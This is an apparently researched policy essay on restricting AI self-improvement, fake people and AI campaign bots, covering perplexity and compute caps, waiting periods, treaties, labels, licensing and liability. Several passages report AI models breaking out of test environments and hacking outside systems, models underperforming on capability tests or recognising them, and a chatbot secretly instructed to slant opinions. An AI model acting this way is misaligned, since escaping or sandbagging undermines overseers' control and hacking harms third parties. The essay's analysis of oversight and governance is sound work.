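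Suppose a model reads a passage and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. Its perplexity on those words is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is easy to calculate and needs no human graders. Developers can also use smaller training runs to estimate the perplexity a large one will reach, so a limit on perplexity could apply before the large run finishes.

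Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different capabilities, which supports his first objection. The third follows from the first, since a company that had reached the limit could move its chips to reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't register. Perplexity can be gamed because it depends on the text used to measure it. A regulator would need a secret passage that no company had trained on, whereas OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

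Even a perfect measure of perplexity would describe the model and not how the laboratory made it. It would therefore suit a ban on superintelligence better than a ban on self-improvement. The alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Limit on | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for capabilities research | Any large research programme, whether people or AI run it | Better algorithms get more out of the same chips |
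| Perplexity | Large advances in pretraining | Ignores gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability scores | Models that can do AI research, however they were trained | Tests become too easy, and models can underperform |
| Share of research done without human review | The closed loop itself | Nobody has agreed how to count it |

The share of unreviewed research is the measure closest to what a narrow ban would forbid. Under the Whitesides bill, federal evaluators could also ask how companies had estimated it. The method matters because the share can change with the unit. If people review 90 out of 100 experiments, the unreviewed share is 10% by number of experiments, but it could be 80% by computing power if the other ten use most of the chips.

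Amodei and Lifland disagree about which kind of limit should come first. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers caps on computing power for research. An official applying a cap would have to check how much computing power a company used, which is already difficult. Under Amodei's rule, the official would also have to decide whether the company's safety work had kept pace. The cap is cruder, because it would slow careful and careless companies equally, but it is the better basis for a penalty. Auditors could then use capability scores and unreviewed work to decide which laboratories to examine first.

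### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei calls this an experiment and may extend it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier.

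A company that only promised to wait could later claim that it had finished training earlier than it did. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to check the date. The company would compute a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and file it with an auditor. The hash would expose any later change to the weights while revealing nothing useful about the model. The wait would start on the filing date, and until it ended the company could use that version only for safety testing. Auditors could check the models running on the research computers against the filed hashes.

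Developers could keep training the model during the wait, because blocking further training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The proposal would also penalize a developer that wrongly treats a new model as too minor an advance to need a wait. Anthropic's version is weak against this kind of misjudgment because the company decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

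This may be the easiest voluntary practice for a legislature to copy. SB 27 already includes a waiting period that would start when a developer last changed the model's weights, though its length is still blank. Enforcement would still depend on complete logs, since a filed hash cannot show that nobody used the model the day before.

### What does a delay buy?

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and the company will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the same delay postpones dangerous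 capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both can be right, because Amodei is comparing Anthropic with its rivals and Lifland is asking when dangerous AI arrives. The gap between six weeks and three days comes mainly from the assumption that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and current models can still run experiments, improve existing models and find better algorithms, and the delayed run can use what they discover. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given during those six weeks.

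A simple calculation shows how this works. If a new model makes research faster by a fraction g, then postponing its use costs:

delay = wait × g ÷ (1 + g)

If the new model would make research 6% faster, a wait of 42 days delays everything that follows by about 2.4 days. If it would make research 50% faster, the delay is 14 days. The company would lose all 42 days only if research stopped completely. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows why the delay depends so heavily on how much each new model speeds up research.

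Waiting periods can cause more delay than postponing a single run because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The table compares their results with the simple formula, assuming six generations of models that each make research 50% faster.

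| Wait for each new model | Simple formula | Gould and Bostock | If research stopped during each wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 days | 37 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 126 days | 360 days |

The close match is partly luck, since the six generations and the 50% are invented. Häggström calculated the 84-day figure by generously assuming that nothing would progress during the waits, and still called the commitment hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped in his first essay for "an extra year or two", which a 60-day wait would not provide.

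All the published estimates come from one group's model, and the group expects AI research to accelerate very quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If new models help research less than they expect, each wait will gain less time, but there will also be less acceleration to restrain.

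The wait has benefits beyond days of delay. Anthropic plans to use its six weeks to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and finding a flaw in that time could matter more than when the model arrives. But a limit on chips looks much more effective than a wait at slowing research itself. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would postpone an intelligence explosion by a year, because it would restrict experiments every day instead of only withholding the newest assistant. To enforce the cap, a regulator would need audited accounts of computing power.

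## Would the bans hold if rivals and open models ignored them?

A national ban binds only the people the country's courts can reach. Critics raise this objection against all three bans, but it is strongest against the ban on self-improvement, because a rival would gain most by ignoring that one.

### Models that nobody can recall

No law can completely stop people from using open-weight models to influence elections or create fake people. Llama 3.1 405B, which passed for human in more than half of its Turing test games, has been free to download since 2024. Anyone can also download Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that researchers made about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A government could forbid new releases, but it could not delete the copies people already have.

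Foreign operators could also get around the bans. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload produced 587 unique pieces of content in the eight months to May 2025, up from 230 over an earlier one-year period. The research groups Reset Tech and Check First attributed much of the increase to cheap AI tools. Before Moldova's election in September 2025, a BBC reporter secretly joined a network that offered about $170 a month for pro-Russian posts and told recruits to write them with ChatGPT. Closed models can therefore produce election propaganda too, if a request looks like ordinary help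 with writing.

These cases are better evidence that foreign operators tried to sway voters than that they succeeded. Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial propaganda service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and decide which posts they should like or comment on. Tens of thousands of real users interacted with the accounts, but no post went viral. Foreign operators have the same trouble reaching voters as campaigns do.

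Suleyman argued that even a partial barrier makes misuse harder and more taboo. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also agreed with someone's comparison of controlling open models to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, calling it "absolutely spot on". He still thought it wrong to keep releasing every new generation of frontier models.

His reply works well for domestic campaigns, which have treasurers, staff who might talk, and a reputation to lose, but poorly for foreign intelligence services. American law already forbids foreigners to spend money on American elections, and spies who ignore that law will ignore the ban too. Platforms that remove fake accounts are a better defence against spies. Even so, voters would still benefit if the candidates obeyed the ban.

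Many of the people who trade in fake people are also foreign, but they want money rather than votes. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2025 that scam centres, many of them in Cambodia and Myanmar, make nearly $40 billion a year. Governments that agree on little else will act against these centres. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running scam compounds, and in January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China.

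### How long could one country hold back alone?

A ban on self-improvement has another weakness, because a rival laboratory can catch up while the law-abiding one waits. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

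A simple formula shows what such a lead is worth. If 1 is the normal pace of progress at the frontier, then:

months until the rival draws level = lead ÷ (rival's pace − leader's pace)

| Lead | Leader stops, rival continues at full pace | Leader stops, rival slows to half pace | Leader slows to 80%, rival continues at full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |

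The middle column may be more realistic than the first. Chinese companies keep up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so they would have nothing new to copy if the American laboratories stopped. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

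Restricting access to advanced chips could also slow Chinese developers. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. According to The Business Times, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

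Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models. The leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released, so their real lead is probably longer, unless somebody steals the weights. If one country stopped completely, a rival would still catch up within months, or perhaps a little over a year. That is long enough to examine a dangerous model or negotiate an agreement, but far too short for the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose. Milder measures, such as waiting periods, look more workable. The last column shows that a country that gives up a fifth of its speed can keep a three-month lead for over a year.

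### The race argument

President Trump argued for racing ahead on AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, using the term he now prefers for AI in general. Roll Call also quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he refused to stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

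People who hold this view argue that AI will decide which country is strongest and that China will not stop, so American limits would give the advantage to a government that would use it worse. Bessent adds that the American lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Some people who want to slow down share part of the worry. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports.

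The argument against a ban assumes that the first country to build powerful AI can keep its lead and control what it has built. The first assumption is doubtful because the lead is only a few months, and rivals narrow it partly by copying. Supporters of a ban mostly dispute the second.

### A danger to whoever wins

If a self-improving AI escapes its developers' control, it endangers the country that built it as well as everyone else. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, they hacked into Hugging Face, a platform used by American developers. A government that understood this danger would want a limit on self-improvement for its own safety, provided its rival accepted one too.

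Whether that is enough to stop a race depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a country values winning at +1, losing at −1 and a catastrophe at −10, and that two countries have equal chances of winning if both race. The table shows the average result for one of them if racing by either or both carries a 5% or 20% risk of catastrophe.

| What the countries do | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
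| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +0.45 | −1.2 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Only its rival races | −1.45 | −2.8 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At 20%, it does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. But if it expects the rival to race, it still races, because it would suffer the catastrophe either way and racing gives it a chance of winning. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the risk exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

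The values are invented, and the risk would probably be lower for a careful country with a long lead, which is an argument for racing. But the example shows why a shared danger isn't enough to produce an agreement, since each government has to believe both that the risk is high and that the other will keep its word. ABC News quotes a senior Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 10%. Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax", and a president who believes that has no reason to hold back, even if a treaty could be enforced perfectly.

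Xi Jinping sounds closer to the supporters of limits. At the September summit in Washington, he said AI development should always remain "under human control". The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but aggressive joint action is very difficult because they believe in AI's competitive value.

### What the international efforts require

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, and the Office of Rep. George Whitesides later counted more than 1,300. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the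 tools for pacing it. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing it did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

Anthropic's statement on AI that builds AI, *When AI builds itself*, has no legal force, and neither does the coordinated pause the company has suggested. Its later decisions to delay a model and to wait before using new ones are voluntary, so it could reverse them if a rival got ahead.

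Trump and Xi, whose governments matter most here, agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American side also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, and Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails.

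When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work. The agreement also does not cover self-improvement, since a laboratory could let AI design its own successors without launching any military operation.

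Vocabulary could also complicate negotiations over a ban. The White House announced that both countries would call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses the term artificial intelligence. If "super intelligence" covers every chatbot, negotiators who want to ban superintelligence will need another name for it.

The written commitments in the Paris Call of 9 November go further, but fewer of the important parties signed it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, and neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, alerts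 about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

One of the ten companies, Black Forest Labs, makes the image generator that researchers have linked to Operation Overload. It releases some of its models openly, and a promise to build a shutdown mechanism has little effect on a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

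UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a framework in which governments manage AI risks together. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also said the leading AI countries must share information about new dangers. Al Jazeera reported that in November he asked governments to develop the framework within a year, with independent oversight. Only the member states can commit themselves to it. In September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had already urged binding safety measures, without the support of the United States or China.

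### A treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues there published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use for training:

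- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or give an existing one more than 10^23 operations of further training.
- Developers must declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them.
- Smaller runs remain free.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

The last rule makes the others enforceable. In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 training operations a second. Sixteen of them would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but five years to reach 10^24, so a cheat with one hidden cluster could not get far. A hundred hidden clusters linked over the internet could reach 10^24, the upper limit, in 18 days, so inspectors would have to trace most of the chips that manufacturers have already sold. The draft combines chip tracking with inspections,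 intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. It allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against countries that persist in dangerous development.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) had already proposed this limit, a global cap of 10^24 operations, in *Taking control*, before the first international AI safety summit, in Britain, which set no such cap. They also wanted one international laboratory, closed to outsiders, to carry on the most advanced research, and officials to rehearse an emergency halt.

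MIRI's draft would cap the number of operations used to train a model. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the limit. A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run at the limit can achieve what once took 27 times as many operations. The draft would therefore also ban research, by people or machines, that makes AI more capable or harder to monitor. That includes self-improvement, but also most of what frontier laboratories do today.

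The treaty would leave existing models in use, so it would not stop anyone from running bots or fake people. Its main weakness is political, because it needs leadership from two governments that have so far agreed to little more than talks and an alert channel.

### Counterfeit money and germ weapons

Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money is more useful internationally than his critics acknowledge. In 1925 Hungarian officials, including the national police chief, were implicated in a plot to forge French 1,000-franc notes. France took the case to the League of Nations, and in 1929 governments agreed on a convention that requires its members to punish forgery of foreign currency as severely as forgery of their own. Police forces share information about forgers through Interpol. Only a few companies make banknote presses and special paper, and makers of copiers and image software voluntarily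 include the kind of banknote detection that Dennett wanted to imitate.

The barrier against counterfeit money has never been complete. The United States accuses North Korea of having printed almost perfect $100 notes for years, and responded by redesigning its notes and putting pressure on a bank it accused of handling the fakes. But counterfeits are still rare enough for money to work. The European Central Bank counted 18 for every million genuine euro notes in 2024, and Suleyman's partial barrier would be a success if it worked half as well.

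The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a closer match for a ban on self-improvement. Nearly 190 countries have promised not to develop or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. Laboratories can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, just as an AI company can use the same chips for lawful and unlawful research, so whether the work breaks the convention depends on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country or an ally may have a veto.

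The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992, after defectors had described the programme.

| | Counterfeit money | Fake people | Germ weapons | Self-improving AI |
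|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Special presses and paper | Ordinary computers and free models | Laboratories with civilian uses | Very large numbers of advanced chips |
| Traces of cheating | Every fake note | Accounts and messages, though people may not recognise them | Few, until a leak or a defector | Visible data centres, but a hidden purpose |
| What a state gains by cheating | Usually little | Some influence or money | Little, if it has nuclear weapons | Possibly a decisive advantage |

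Countries could cooperate against fake people as they do against counterfeit money, with joint police work and a duty to punish crimes against foreigners. Controlling the equipment would be much harder than it is with money, because anyone can copy a model for free. Nobody can redesign the human voice to make it harder to fake, either, the way a central bank can replace a banknote that forgers have learned to copy.

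A ban on self-improvement would be easier to verify than the ban on germ weapons, because satellites and electricity records can reveal a huge data centre, whereas a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. But countries would have more reason to cheat. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Few people in Washington or Beijing think that AI adds little. Cheating could also do harm faster. The world survived nearly two decades of Soviet deception about germ weapons, but a closed loop of AI self-improvement might need only months to do its damage.

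A treaty on self-improvement would therefore need the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections", Roll Call reports. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, objecting that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose companies' secrets. AI companies could raise the same objections to inspections of their laboratories.

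## Would labels, licences or liability work better than bans?

Many critics of the three bans accept that the dangers need a response but want a milder one. They usually propose labels for AI campaigning and fake people, and monitoring, licences and lawsuits for self-improvement. Researchers have tested labels in experiments, but the proposals for frontier AI exist mostly as bills.

### Does a label weaken the message?

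In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an argument that GPT-4o had written for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

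The argument raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Support rose 0.1 points more among readers who saw the label than among those who did not (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The two groups rated the argument about equally accurate and were about equally willing to share it. The label did correct a common mistake, since 95% of the readers who saw it believed it, while 39% of those who did not see it thought a human had written the text.

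Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on live conversations a week before the EU's chatbot disclosure rule took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot about one of 60 policy issues and presented it as outreach from a campaign. The bot behaved the same way for everyone, but people saw different disclosures:

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the campaign's position |
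|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the bot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the bot or how manipulative they found it. This is not surprising, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about bots that pass as human. Gallegos and colleagues' study is better evidence on this, since many of its readers believed a person had written the text.

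Neither study tested a message that depends on the writer's own life, like the invented assault survivor's on Reddit. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label would weaken AI messages more if they sounded more human than the fact-based ones in their study.

Older findings on labels are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with such labels. Some of these studies asked people to rate a message, but people can rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it.

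### A label that states the purpose

Telling people what the bot was trying to do halved its effect. People who were told argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, but they did not leave the chat sooner. If telling people also halved a campaign bot's effect on votes, the 350 votes in the earlier presidential example would fall to about 175.

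This suggests a rule stricter than a simple label but looser than a ban on canvassing bots. A campaign could use a bot if it told voters whom the bot supports and how it will try to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr take the EU's political advertising rules as their model. A ban would remove the remaining half of the effect, but it would also keep voters from hearing arguments they might find useful.

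The result may not carry over fully to real campaigns. The card people saw quoted an instruction to hide the goal of persuading them. That instruction may have caused much of the reaction, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to reveal. People might also stop noticing the disclosure after seeing it many times. A campaign could also describe a pushy bot as a neutral guide, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

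Disclosing instructions would also help expose hidden political slant in ordinary chatbots, which a ban on campaign bots would not cover. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Labelling Grok as an AI would not have helped, because its users already knew that. Velez and colleagues tested a similar slant by secretly instructing their assistant to present social media favourably, then paying people to discuss social media with it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If companies had to publish any political instructions they gave their assistants, outsiders could look for this kind of slant.

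### What labels do for trust

If labels inform people but don't weaken persuasion, they are a poor substitute for a ban on campaign bots. They are a much better substitute for a ban on fake people, because Dennett and Harari wanted people to know whether they were dealing with a human being. Once labels identify the machines, someone on a dating site can leave and a politician can discount a thousand automated letters, even if the machines are as persuasive as before.

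Labels might also lead people to trust unlabelled content too much. No published experiment appears to have measured this for AI-written text, but a 2020 study of fact-checking by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

Suppose 20 of every 100 accounts are bots, and 16 of those bots label themselves as the law requires. Only 4 of the 84 unlabelled accounts are bots, or about 5%, compared with 20% before. Readers would be right to trust unlabelled accounts more on average, but the four unlabelled bots belong to operators who ignored the law and are more likely to be fraudsters. A ban would have the same problem, since those operators would ignore it too.

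Labels can also hurt honest people. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, cited by Gallegos and colleagues, found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because readers assumed AI had done all the work. Labelling every text AI had helped with would therefore penalise someone who used it only to correct their English.

A ban on fake people would be much like a disclosure law unless it also covered humanlike AI that is clearly labelled as AI. That broader ban could prevent some unhealthy attachments to companion apps, but it would also take the apps away from people who know they are talking to AI and like it.

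### Monitoring and testing

The mildest bill on self-improvement, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would mainly give the government information. Rep. George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it with Pat Harrigan, a Republican. According to Whitesides's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would do the monitoring and could request companies' figures on AI-driven research as part of its testing agreements with them.

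The official description mentions no power to stop the research. A closed loop would stay legal, but officials would be more likely to know about it. They would also learn about research that was accelerating while people were still involved, which a narrow ban would not cover. The data could later help Congress decide what to forbid.

In September 2025 U.S. senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. It would apply only to developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

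But the bill would require developers only to take the tests, not to pass them. It also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a laboratory could use a model internally to design its successor without that counting as deployment. The department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days. It would also have to develop options, potentially including nationalisation, for controlling superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

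Many campaigners think monitoring alone is not enough. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations called for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

### Approval before release, or earlier

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the system relies on independent organisations to check the models. The Act could block the release of a model that helps people make weapons, which a ban on self-improvement would not cover.

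Approval before release comes too late for some dangers. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies during testing in May, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, also during testing. A laboratory could likewise run a closed self-improvement loop for months before asking to release anything. Independent monitors inside the companies might notice such a loop, and Senator Schiff called them one of the most promising ideas in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

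The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Under the draft, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. States could adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

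The draft would also let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could also slow a laboratory whose staff approved every step, which a ban on closed loops could not do.

The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months. In the earlier model of self-improvement, with r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, software quality would double four times before the main rules took effect. A short, immediate ban on closed loops could cover that gap.

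### Aguirre's conditional rule

Anthony Aguirre's rule would apply even earlier, because before building a more powerful system, a developer would have to show an independent authority that it could control the system. Officials would not have to prove that the system was dangerous.

But nobody yet knows how to provide that proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a similar point and proposes licensing private verifiers, partly to attract money and talent to the science of testing.

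Demonstrating "high assurance" through testing could take a very large number of tests. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would mean little if the model recognised the tests or if real use differed from them. The developer would therefore also need evidence about how the model works, or controls that hold even if the model misbehaves.

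### Making developers pay

The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help outsiders sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes the idea of a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

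Such laws could help a company hacked by an escaped AI agent, even if the agent never tried to improve itself. They could also work alongside licences. In a separate proposal, ARI argues that following federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage and the company could pay at most $500 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore justifies spending only up to $5 billion on prevention, a twentieth of what the risk would justify. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no courts left to hear a lawsuit.

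The table compares these tools with a narrow ban on closed loops.

| Tool | What it could address that the ban would not | What the ban would stop that it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Whitesides and Harrigan's monitoring | Hidden acceleration while people are still involved | Any closed loop, since officials could only watch |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing | Release of a model whose developer refuses tests | A closed loop inside a laboratory |
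| MONITOR Act | Release of a model that is dangerous for other reasons | A closed loop that runs before the developer seeks approval |
| SAFE AI draft | Fast growth in capabilities under human supervision | A closed loop in the first 18 months, unless officials use emergency powers |
| Aguirre's rule | A more powerful system built entirely by people | A loop that makes AI cheaper without making it more powerful |
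| Liability | Harm from an AI that is not improving itself | A closed loop that has not yet hurt anyone |

### The case against bans

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects most strongly to the loss of benefits under a ban. In a statement on the Sanders-Casar bill, ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices, whereas many of the worst risks remain speculative. It wants safety research to proceed alongside the development of more powerful systems.

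This is a strong objection to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but a weaker one to a ban on closed loops. If a treatment arrived in six years instead of five because people had to approve each new model, patients would lose a year of its benefits. That would be a serious loss, but a much smaller one than never having the treatment. Castro also says that AI's benefits are already tangible, but those come from existing models, which a narrow ban would leave in use. The benefits of later models, like the risks, are forecasts.

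Critics of regulation also fear that it protects the largest companies from competition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing frontier models in 2023. Licensing does favour companies that can afford lawyers and long delays, and a fine of $1 million a day would hurt a start-up far more than a large company. A ban on closed loops, however, would mostly restrict the few companies with enough chips to run one. A pause in all advanced development raises a bigger concern, because the leading companies could keep selling their models while newcomers waited for permission to catch up.

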